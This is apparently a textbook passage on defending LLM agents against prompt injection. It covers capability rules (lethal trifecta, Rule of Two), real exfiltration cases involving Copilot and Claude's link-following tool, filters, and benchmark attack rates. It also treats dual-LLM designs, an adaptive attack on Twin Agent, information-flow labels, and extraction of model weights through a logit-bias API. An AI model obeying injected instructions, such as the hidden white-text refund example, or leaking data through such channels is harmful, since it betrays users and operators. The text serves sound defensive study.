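A team deciding whether an agent needs this much redesign can start by checking for three capabilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Together they let an attacker steal data, and removing any one of them prevents the attack. Willison usually recommends removing the channel for sending data out, because that reduces the agent's usefulness least.

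The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or pay refunds doesn't need any data to come out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases by widening the last item. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
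- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta illustrates the choice with an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its developers could remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. They could restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

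An agent can also change from one pair to another during a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the context.

But two of the three properties can be enough to cause harm. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks it as safe to combine untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. If the shop's agent could read emails and pay refunds but not open customer records, it would arguably pass the test, yet a stranger could still get it to pay out $50 at a time. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

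It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has a given property, such as the ability to communicate externally. Willison's collected posts, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describe a 2026 case in which Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, could email its own user without approval. Although the emails went to the user, they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the request for an image could carry a download link to the user's files.

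In the other case, Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool so that an attacker couldn't make it visit an address containing stolen data. The tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out private details by following the links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

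Applying either check to a whole system can hide a good design. The shop's new agent as a whole still has all three properties, but its quarantined model has only the first, and its privileged model has the other two and receives a form with a few permitted values. A team learns more by applying the checks to each component and then examining what passes between components.

### The case for better models and filters

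Many developers would prefer to keep a single capable agent and make it harder to fool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 41 papers on defences, describes several ways to do this. Developers can fine-tune a model to continue with its assigned task when hostile instructions appear in its input. They can put a filter in front of it, often a second model that reads incoming text and flags likely attacks. They can also monitor the model's internal activity, since its attention may shift from the operator's instructions to the injected ones.

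None of these methods limits what an honest user can ask for, although a filter sometimes blocks harmless text. Supporters can also point to rapid improvement. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, software decides whether each action may go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the mode on 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

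If the attempts were independent, 720 failures would suggest that the true success rate is below about 0.4% for attacks of the kind tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that any filter might miss. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files with a certain command before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but it runs a second package that steals data. In a separate test of clearly dangerous commands, auto mode would have blocked 89% and let the rest run.

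Developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The figures below are from three 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
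| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct attacks, written by the user | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
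| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |

The companies used different tests, so the table doesn't rank their models. The results also depend heavily on the task. The same Claude model resisted every attack while coding, but only about five in six single attempts while using a graphical interface. After 200 attempts on the graphical interface, the success rate was 78.6%. It would have been nearly 100% well before then if the attempts had been independent, which suggests that repeated attempts succeed with some attacks but not with others. The shop's agent reads emails, so the rates for indirect attacks are the most relevant to it.

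Newer models may resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan. But defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse when attackers adapt to them.

Supporters of better models can claim that most attacks now fail in testing and that the agent keeps nearly all its abilities, but they can't say how often a new kind of attack will succeed. Supporters of separation can claim that no wording will make a component use a tool the harness blocks. That claim depends on the harness being free of errors, and it doesn't cover the content that passes through permitted calls.

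The two sides also apply different standards. Willison considers a 99% success rate against attacks a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. Xiang and colleagues reply that human assistants fall for fraudulent emails too. They consider it reasonable for general-purpose agents to aim for a level of security where easy attacks are unlikely to succeed and serious ones require substantial resources.

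The stricter standard makes more sense where one successful attack would be very harmful, such as one that copied the shop's whole customer database. A 3% success rate against a $50 refund might be tolerable if staff notice repeated attempts. Most systems can use both approaches. OpenAI trains its models to resist injection, and in June 2026 it also introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. The shop likewise uses both approaches, picking a model that does well on injection tests for both roles in its dual LLM design.

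### Recovering lost utility

Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, to measure how much separation reduces an agent's usefulness. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. The tester plants malicious instructions in the results of the agent's tool calls, then measures how often the agent completes its tasks and how often the attacks succeed.

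CaMeL, a system based on code-then-execute, shows how much a defence can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks, half as many as an undefended agent. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL because the researchers let it retry a failed step fewer times than usual to save computing costs. CaMeL's developers had reported about 35%.

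Fixed plans often fail for ordinary reasons. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The service returns an error message that the address in the agent's plan is no longer in use. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance because each error message determines what to try next. Xiang and colleagues therefore argue that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans, even though this lets outside text influence those plans.

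One suggestion is to have a model judge each proposed change to the agent's plan without seeing the text that prompted it. The judge would see only a structured record of the old and new plans. Another suggestion is to have an LLM write a small checking program for a single step. If the agent needs a company's fourth-quarter revenue from a web page, the program might accept only a number from the correct table cell and ignore every paragraph of text. An attacker who can edit the table could still change the number. Both suggestions are proposals for research.

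AgentDojo is a weak test of this problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and its attacks are fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues built another benchmark, AgentPI, for tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds, such as following the settings in a configuration file. They tested eight defences, and none combined trustworthiness, high utility and speed. Some of those that control an agent's actions used up to three times the normal amount of computation, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. None of the 41 papers they surveyed offers a defence against attacks that only stop an agent from working, for example by trapping it in an endless loop.

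Twin Agent is designed to keep the separation while letting the agent adapt as it works. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that can't read that text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step. A filter checks every hint for signs of an attack, and the Safe Agent's instructions tell it to treat hints as background information.

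The design relies on the observation that attackers usually need a long text to manipulate recent models, so a short hint leaves them little room to do it. Hu, Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on AgentDojo, on 232 software bugs with malicious instructions added to the bug reports, and on 60 tasks in customer management and finance.

| Test and model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
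| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Customer management and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer management and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
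| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The two agents without hints fixed no bugs because the agent that edited the code never learned what the bug was. This setup is stricter than the dual LLM pattern, which lets some values through, so the comparison makes Twin Agent look better than it should. The AgentDojo average also hides a large loss on the Slack tasks, where utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while it rose in the other three settings.

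All these results are for fixed attacks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues also built an attack that exploited the design of the bug-fixing version. An attacking LLM wrote malicious hints and revised them over 100 rounds of feedback. The researchers then added an instruction to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of the best hints word for word, and it always did. Hints got past the filter in 57 of the 232 tasks. In 11 of those 57, the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action, for an overall success rate of 4.7%.

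When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded, so chance played a large part. However, an attacker who can file unlimited bug reports could keep trying. Longer hints raised both utility and the attacker's chances. With short hints, the system cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent. Hu, Jacob and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and the design is a compromise under Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule because some untrusted text still reaches the agent that acts.

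For the shop, 100 characters of free text would be too many. The attacks on Twin Agent tried to make it do something unrelated to its task, which may well take a long, persuasive message. But a lie about the task can be very short. "Manager has already approved this refund" is 40 characters, so the shop keeps its form, which has no field for a manager's approval.

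## Tracking where data came from and limiting where it goes

The shop's form keeps a stranger's wording away from the model that requests refunds. But the values in the form still go into tool calls, replies and case notes, and the harness doesn't record that a stranger supplied them. With information-flow control, the harness labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, works out a label for anything made from it, and blocks actions that would send data somewhere its label doesn't allow.

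With information-flow control, ordinary code in the harness can decide what to allow, because it only needs a record that part of the context came from an email. It doesn't have to recognise an attack from its wording, as a filter does.

### Labels and how they combine

A label records the data's integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality, which is the set of people who may read it. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-running agents, connects confidentiality to the older Bell–LaPadula security model, under which sensitive data must not reach anyone who isn't authorized to receive it. It connects integrity to the Biba model, also older, under which low-integrity data must not influence actions that require higher integrity.

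Data may move only to a place with an equally or more restrictive label. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so T ⊑ U, because trusted data can safely join untrusted data but not the reverse. A smaller set of readers is more restrictive. For two labels with integrity i and readers c,

(i<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>) ⊑ (i<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>) if i<sub>1</sub> ⊑ i<sub>2</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> ⊇ c<sub>2</sub>.

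Some labels have no order between them. A public web page is untrusted but open to everyone, while a payroll file is trusted but restricted to staff, so neither may flow to the other. Every pair of labels still has a join, written ⊔, the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Security researchers have used orderings of this kind, called lattices, to control information flow since 1976.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read it (c<sub>1</sub> ∩ c<sub>2</sub>). For example, if a note draws on an email that staff and Ana may read and a record that staff and Ben may read, only staff may read the note.

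Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced an LLM's output. The cautious rule is therefore to give the output the join of everything in the context:

ℓ<sub>context</sub> = ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>2</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub>.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic checks for the harness to run before a tool call. The trusted-action check applies to consequential calls, such as payments. It requires both the decision to call the tool and every value passed to it to be trusted. If ℓ<sub>f</sub> is the label of the decision and ℓ<sub>a</sub> the label of each value a, then

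integrity(ℓ<sub>f</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>a1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>an</sub>) = T.

The permitted-flow check applies to calls that send data out. It requires that everyone who will receive a value is allowed to read it. Formally, R ⊆ c<sub>a</sub> must hold, where R is the set of recipients and c<sub>a</sub> is the set of permitted readers.

### An injected email in the shop

Suppose the shop still used its original design, in which one model has every tool. Ana, a customer who has proved her identity, complains about a late parcel. She adds white text below the complaint telling the assistant to refund $50 for another order, which arrived in good condition.

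| Step | New data | Its label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions and refund policy | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| 2 | Ana's email | U, staff and Ana | U, staff and Ana |
| 3 | Ana's account record, without any text that customers typed | T, staff and Ana | U, staff and Ana |
| 4 | The model's request for a $50 refund | U, staff and Ana | The harness blocks the call |

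The harness allows step 3 because the lookup changes nothing and ordinary code supplies Ana's customer number. By step 4 the model has followed the hidden line, but the context has been untrusted since the email arrived. The refund request is therefore untrusted too and fails the trusted-action check, however the hidden line is worded.

The permitted-flow check applies to the reply. If a fault in the lookup tool also let the agent open Ben's record, the context's readers would shrink to {staff, Ana} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}. The harness would then block any reply to Ana, even one that didn't mention Ben.

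An honest email about a cracked kettle gets the same label as Ana's, so the harness would block that $30 refund too. Most research on information-flow control for agents is about allowing legitimate actions like this without losing the protection.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed to keep the agent's context trusted for as long as possible. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES replaces that data with a variable name, as in the dual LLM pattern, and leaves the rest visible. For example, it might show the model an email's date, which the mail system wrote, but hide the body.

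Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The agent calls the email tool, and FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The agent asks an isolated LLM, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The agent sends the summary to the colleague without reading it.

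The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context, so a policy for the Slack tool can require both to be trusted while allowing the message's content to be untrusted. An attacker could still use one of the emails to make the summary empty or misleading.

Some tasks need the agent to learn something from the hidden text. For example, an agent that adds meeting requests to a calendar has to know whether an email contains one. FIDES can have the isolated LLM answer only yes or no, then show that answer to the agent. It adds the type of answer to the label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

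yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text.

A developer may then write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes-or-no answer but rejects untrusted free text. The attacker can still control the answer, but it carries at most one bit of information.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and they did not use the exception for short answers.

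| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged were not. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

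The checks stopped every attack in both designs. Hiding data was not enough without them, because the model could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks on, hiding data raised the average completion rate from about 42% to 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

Some of the lost tasks were ones that the policy should block, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it lists. In others, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or fetched untrusted data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, made better use of FIDES and completed 68% of the travel tasks with the checks on. Better models may therefore complete more tasks under this kind of security, though not those the policy forbids.

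### Noninterference and what FIDES leaves out

The strongest traditional guarantee for information flow is noninterference. It means that changing the secret inputs to a program never changes anything the public can see. Write x =<sub>L</sub> y if two inputs x and y agree on all their public parts. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

x =<sub>L</sub> y ⟹ P(x) =<sub>L</sub> P(y).

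The same formula works for integrity, with "trusted" in place of "public". Every trusted output must then stay the same when a malicious email replaces a legitimate one.

FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or processes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent might send the fixed message "Hello" only when a customer's balance is above $10,000. The message contains no private data, but receiving it reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing such leaks would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then call almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

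Even an agent that does exactly what its user asks may have to break noninterference. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant whose user has told it to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Its replies depend on private data by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never acts on instructions in untrusted text. Under this definition, the real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the imaginary agent would also reveal.

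One way to meet this standard is to permanently revoke every tool that an injection could call, and to do so before the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that this works for any fixed plan, provided that each injection causes only one tool call and that a schedule set in advance determines when the model obeys. However, the agent then can't use those tools for legitimate work, such as replying to an email it has just read.

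### What LLMbda proves

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in an LLMbda program and every conversation with an LLM has a label. A program can do part of its work in a separate conversation so that untrusted text doesn't affect the main conversation's label. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code an LLM writes while the agent is running.

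An LLM's outputs are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome q from two starting points that look the same to that observer. The theorem states that some ω exists, with total probability at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical, so the observer learns nothing about the hidden inputs. If it sometimes stops on an error or never finishes, a hidden input may affect how often that happens. Garby and colleagues also proved a limit on this leak:

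½ Σ<sub>q</sub> |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d<sub>μ</sub> + d<sub>ν</sub>) / 2,

where d<sub>μ</sub> and d<sub>ν</sub> are the probabilities of not finishing. If those are 4% and 0%, for example, the difference is at most 0.02.

The proof constructs ω from a second way of running the program, which skips any step that depends on data the observer may not see and substitutes an empty value. This version therefore behaves identically from both starting points. It also reaches each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does, because skipping steps can only remove chances to get stuck.

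Such proofs are useful because label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, the system based on code-then-execute, raises a variable's label only in branches of a program that run, which lets an attacker exploit skipped branches. If a secret condition makes the program skip a line that would have changed a variable, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, and a later public message can reveal that value. LLMbda stops a program from changing a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

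The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems and their link to the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs. The theorems assume that each LLM response depends only on chance and the conversation the program sends, but not that the model is honest or competent. The developer must still label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues modelled tools and data inside the language, so the theorems don't cover what a real bank or mail server does.

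The approach was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an agent called Randori. Randori writes a program for the user's task and tries it out on simulated data, where it can correct mistakes without reading anything untrusted. It then runs the finished program on the real data. The table compares Randori with CaMeL when both use the model MiMo-v2.5.

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
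|---|---|---|
| Randori, may mark some untrusted data as trusted | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, may not do so | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. The attacks were also easier to resist than you would expect from their number. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the agent's program, so fixing the program in advance was enough to defeat nearly all of these attacks.

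Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the more permissive Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, and labels couldn't show that the payment request was false.

### When labels spread too far

Joining labels never makes them less restrictive, so when an agent reads from many sources, more and more of its data is labelled untrusted or confidential until the agent can do very little. This problem is called label creep.

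Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. They simulated groups of agents working on tasks of usually 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. They estimated lost utility from the share of calls that introduced or ran with a sensitive label. The simulation used no LLM, so it measured how labels spread, not how many real tasks an agent would complete.

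Layouts in which more agents could communicate directly lost less utility. The correlation between the share of possible links that were present and the utility lost was as strong as −0.96. When data has to pass through an intermediate agent, that agent acquires the data's label too. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, as did dividing the work among more agents. But more agents need more monitoring, since five agents that can all communicate directly have 10 links between them and 20 agents have 190.

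Even the best possible layout lost some utility, because a task that uses sensitive data must carry that data's label somewhere. Gregory and colleagues concluded that agents also need controlled ways to relax labels.

More precise tracking could remove unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, with an agent based on the Qwen3-8B model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. *GIF* (2026) estimates the influence of individual tokens, then has another LLM decide whether to allow the action. These methods make agents more useful, but their estimates can be wrong, which weakens the guarantee that labels provide.

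Planning can help without relaxing any labels. In *FIDES*-style systems, the model often chooses a step that the harness blocks. Prudentia, the planner described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), takes the policies into account when choosing steps. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving the planner access to them.

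### Relaxing a label deliberately

Declassification lets more people read a piece of data, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. Both are exceptions to the normal rules, so a careful design keeps them few and easy to audit. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, follows earlier research in classifying declassification rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. The software limits each release to one exact piece of data and one recipient, and the agent can use that release only once.

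Endorsement works best on values from a short list. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a separate conversation assigns an email to one of n categories, and the program endorses only the category. An attacker can choose a false category, but the choice conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Their second theorem shows that endorsing data this way cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

The shop's form is already a kind of endorsement. If the form offers six types of problem and four remedies, an attacker can choose from 24 combinations for each order, or about 4.6 bits. That is too little to carry a persuasive message, but one bit is enough to request a refund. The shop therefore endorses a request only after the request also passes the refund checks in ordinary code. The harness logs each endorsement with the email it came from.

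Declassifying free text is harder because it requires judging what the text means. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share data. Where necessary, a separate LLM compares the proposed output with the protected records. This LLM doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to persuade it. In tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The tests covered people trying to obtain private data through ordinary requests and excluded prompt injection.

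A person can also approve an action that the labels would block, but the approval should cover only the exact call, including its contents. Dongol describes an agent that asks its user, Alice, to approve a reply but treats her approval as permission for the next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can then make the agent send private data under that permission before Alice's reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the harness blocks the injected message. Even then, someone who can time the agent's messages might learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

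### Web pages and the number of approvals

Labels are harder to assign on web pages than in a mail system. A single shopping page can contain the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and a customer's card details. A click may open another page or place an order. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that labels the individual elements of such pages.

In SPIDES, the user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators add labels to their pages' code. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. Like FIDES, it hides any element that would make the agent's context more restrictive. If the agent opens a hidden review, its context becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.

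Clicking on a trusted website requires a trusted context and trusted inputs, since the click might use the customer's account. Filling in a form without submitting it can pass either the trusted-action check or the permitted-flow check. The trusted-action check allows the agent to send private data to a new place if no attacker could have influenced the decision. Otherwise, the permitted-flow check allows the data to go only to sites already allowed to read it. When an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user for approval.

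Frequent requests would defeat the purpose of an agent, so Zverev and colleagues measured

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks.

If an agent completes one task with no approvals, a second with one and a third with three, but fails a fourth, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. An agent that asks for approval of everything would score badly when k, the number of approvals allowed, is low.

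The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To test the worst case, for most attacks they replaced the model's choice with the attacker's chosen actions whenever the attacker's instruction reached the model. They compared SPIDES with two other defences. SOPGuard asks for approval when data moves between websites, while UCM hides text written by a site's users and never asks for approval.

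| Defence | Successful attacks, range across models |
|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. SOPGuard needed only 0.22 but offered much less protection. The researchers then added approvals to the other two defences so that all three gave the same guarantees. With a limit of eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than either of the others with every model. It cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

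The zero attack rate depends partly on how Zverev and colleagues simulated the user, who always recognises a dangerous request for approval. A real user who has approved several harmless requests may approve a harmful one without reading it. The number of approval requests therefore matters for security as well as convenience.

### Where the guarantees stop

A system that enforces labels perfectly still fails if the labels are wrong. SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted website as trusted and public, so an operator who forgets to label customer reviews lets them influence purchases. This reduces the labelling work but departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults. The shop's harness instead treats unlabelled data as untrusted and readable only by staff. Some replies will fail until an engineer adds the missing label, but a forgotten label can't expose a customer's record.

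Labels can also be wrong at the source. Many systems trust anything the user types, but an attacker may trick the user into pasting in a malicious instruction, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

Policies can also contain mistakes. If an engineer forgets to list a new tool for changing delivery addresses as consequential, the harness may let an untrusted email trigger it, even if every label is correct. *SPA* notes that detailed rules for individual tools can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete. A label that covers a whole website can also be too broad, so SPIDES may allow an agent to send a private message to the wrong person on the right site.

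There is still little evidence on how these defences hold up against attackers who study them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most published results come from fixed sets of attacks. Their own adaptive attack failed against Progent, the software that limits tool calls, but they regard that small test, which did not involve FIDES, as preliminary. The worst-case test of SPIDES was more demanding in one respect, because most of its attacks did not depend on finding words that would fool the model, but it still assumed correct labels.

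Labels cannot show whether a permitted statement is true. A false claim of damage can pass every check even when all the labels are correct, so the shop still relies on the refund tool's own limits to keep the loss small.

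## Securing the APIs a system offers and calls

The refund tool is an API, and the agent reaches its rented model through another. The model company's API serves thousands of customers, and the company must stop any of them from overloading it or copying the model. The refund tool must instead check who authorized each request, because the agent may be passing on a stranger's instructions.

ETSI's standard covers both the APIs a system offers and those it calls. Provision 5.2.2-1 requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify suitable measures for securing APIs, models, data and processing pipelines. Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls against attacks through it, such as a rate limit that slows attempts to reverse-engineer the model.

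### Controls on a model's API

Most model companies identify a customer by an API key, a long random string that the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, so thieves run models at the victim's expense or resell the access. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that one such theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Credentials that expire within an hour are safer, but the shop's provider supports only keys. The engineers create separate keys for the quarantined model, the privileged model and the test system, each with its own spending limit, so they can cancel a leaked key without stopping everything else.

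A limit on the number of requests is not enough, because requests to an LLM vary enormously in cost. With n<sub>in</sub> input tokens at price p<sub>in</sub> and n<sub>out</sub> output tokens at price p<sub>out</sub>,

cost = n<sub>in</sub> × p<sub>in</sub> + n<sub>out</sub> × p<sub>out</sub>.

Suppose a million input tokens cost $3 and a million output tokens cost $15. A request with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 1.35 cents, while one with 150,000 in and 8,000 out costs 57 cents. A limit of 60 requests a minute would let a customer spend 81 cents a minute on the first kind or $34 on the second. Providers therefore also limit tokens and spending. Because they can't know the length of an answer in advance, they can reserve the cost of the longest answer the request allows and release the unused part afterwards.

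An agent also needs a limit for each task, since one email can start a long loop of model calls. The shop allows ten calls and 20 cents per email, and staff handle any email that needs more. The shop also limits how many emails it processes from each sender, so that one person can't use up the day's budget and stop the agent for everyone.

Input checks reject requests that are too large, contain unexpected file types or set fields that the caller is not allowed to control. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on a rented model must not let its users replace the system prompt or choose a more expensive model. Output checks enforce a maximum length and the agreed format, and scan for data that should never leave the system, such as passwords.

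Error messages can also leak information. If someone asks about an order that isn't theirs, the reply "this order belongs to another customer" confirms that the order number is real. A safer API returns the same message whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, and records the real reason in its own log.

### What output scores revealed

An API that returns too much detail can also expose the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial models through public APIs.

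Before a model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last step in computing the scores is usually a matrix multiplication,

z = Wh,

where z is the list of scores, h is a shorter list of numbers that the model has computed from the context, and W is a fixed matrix that forms part of the weights. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and h has 1,024 numbers, W has 50,000 rows and 1,024 columns.

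Each list of scores therefore contains 50,000 numbers but has only 1,024 degrees of freedom. If h had just two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, and an attacker who had collected two unrelated lists could write every further list as a combination of them.

The real attack works the same way. The attacker sends more than 1,024 different prompts and puts the resulting lists side by side in a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden lists. The number of independent columns in Q, called its rank, can't exceed the length of h. Measuring the rank reveals that length, which companies often keep secret. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then recovers WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. WG is the same layer as W in different coordinates.

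The APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score, for example to discourage a particular word. An attacker could add a large bias to push any token into the returned group, then subtract the bias to find that token's original score relative to another token. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the full list.

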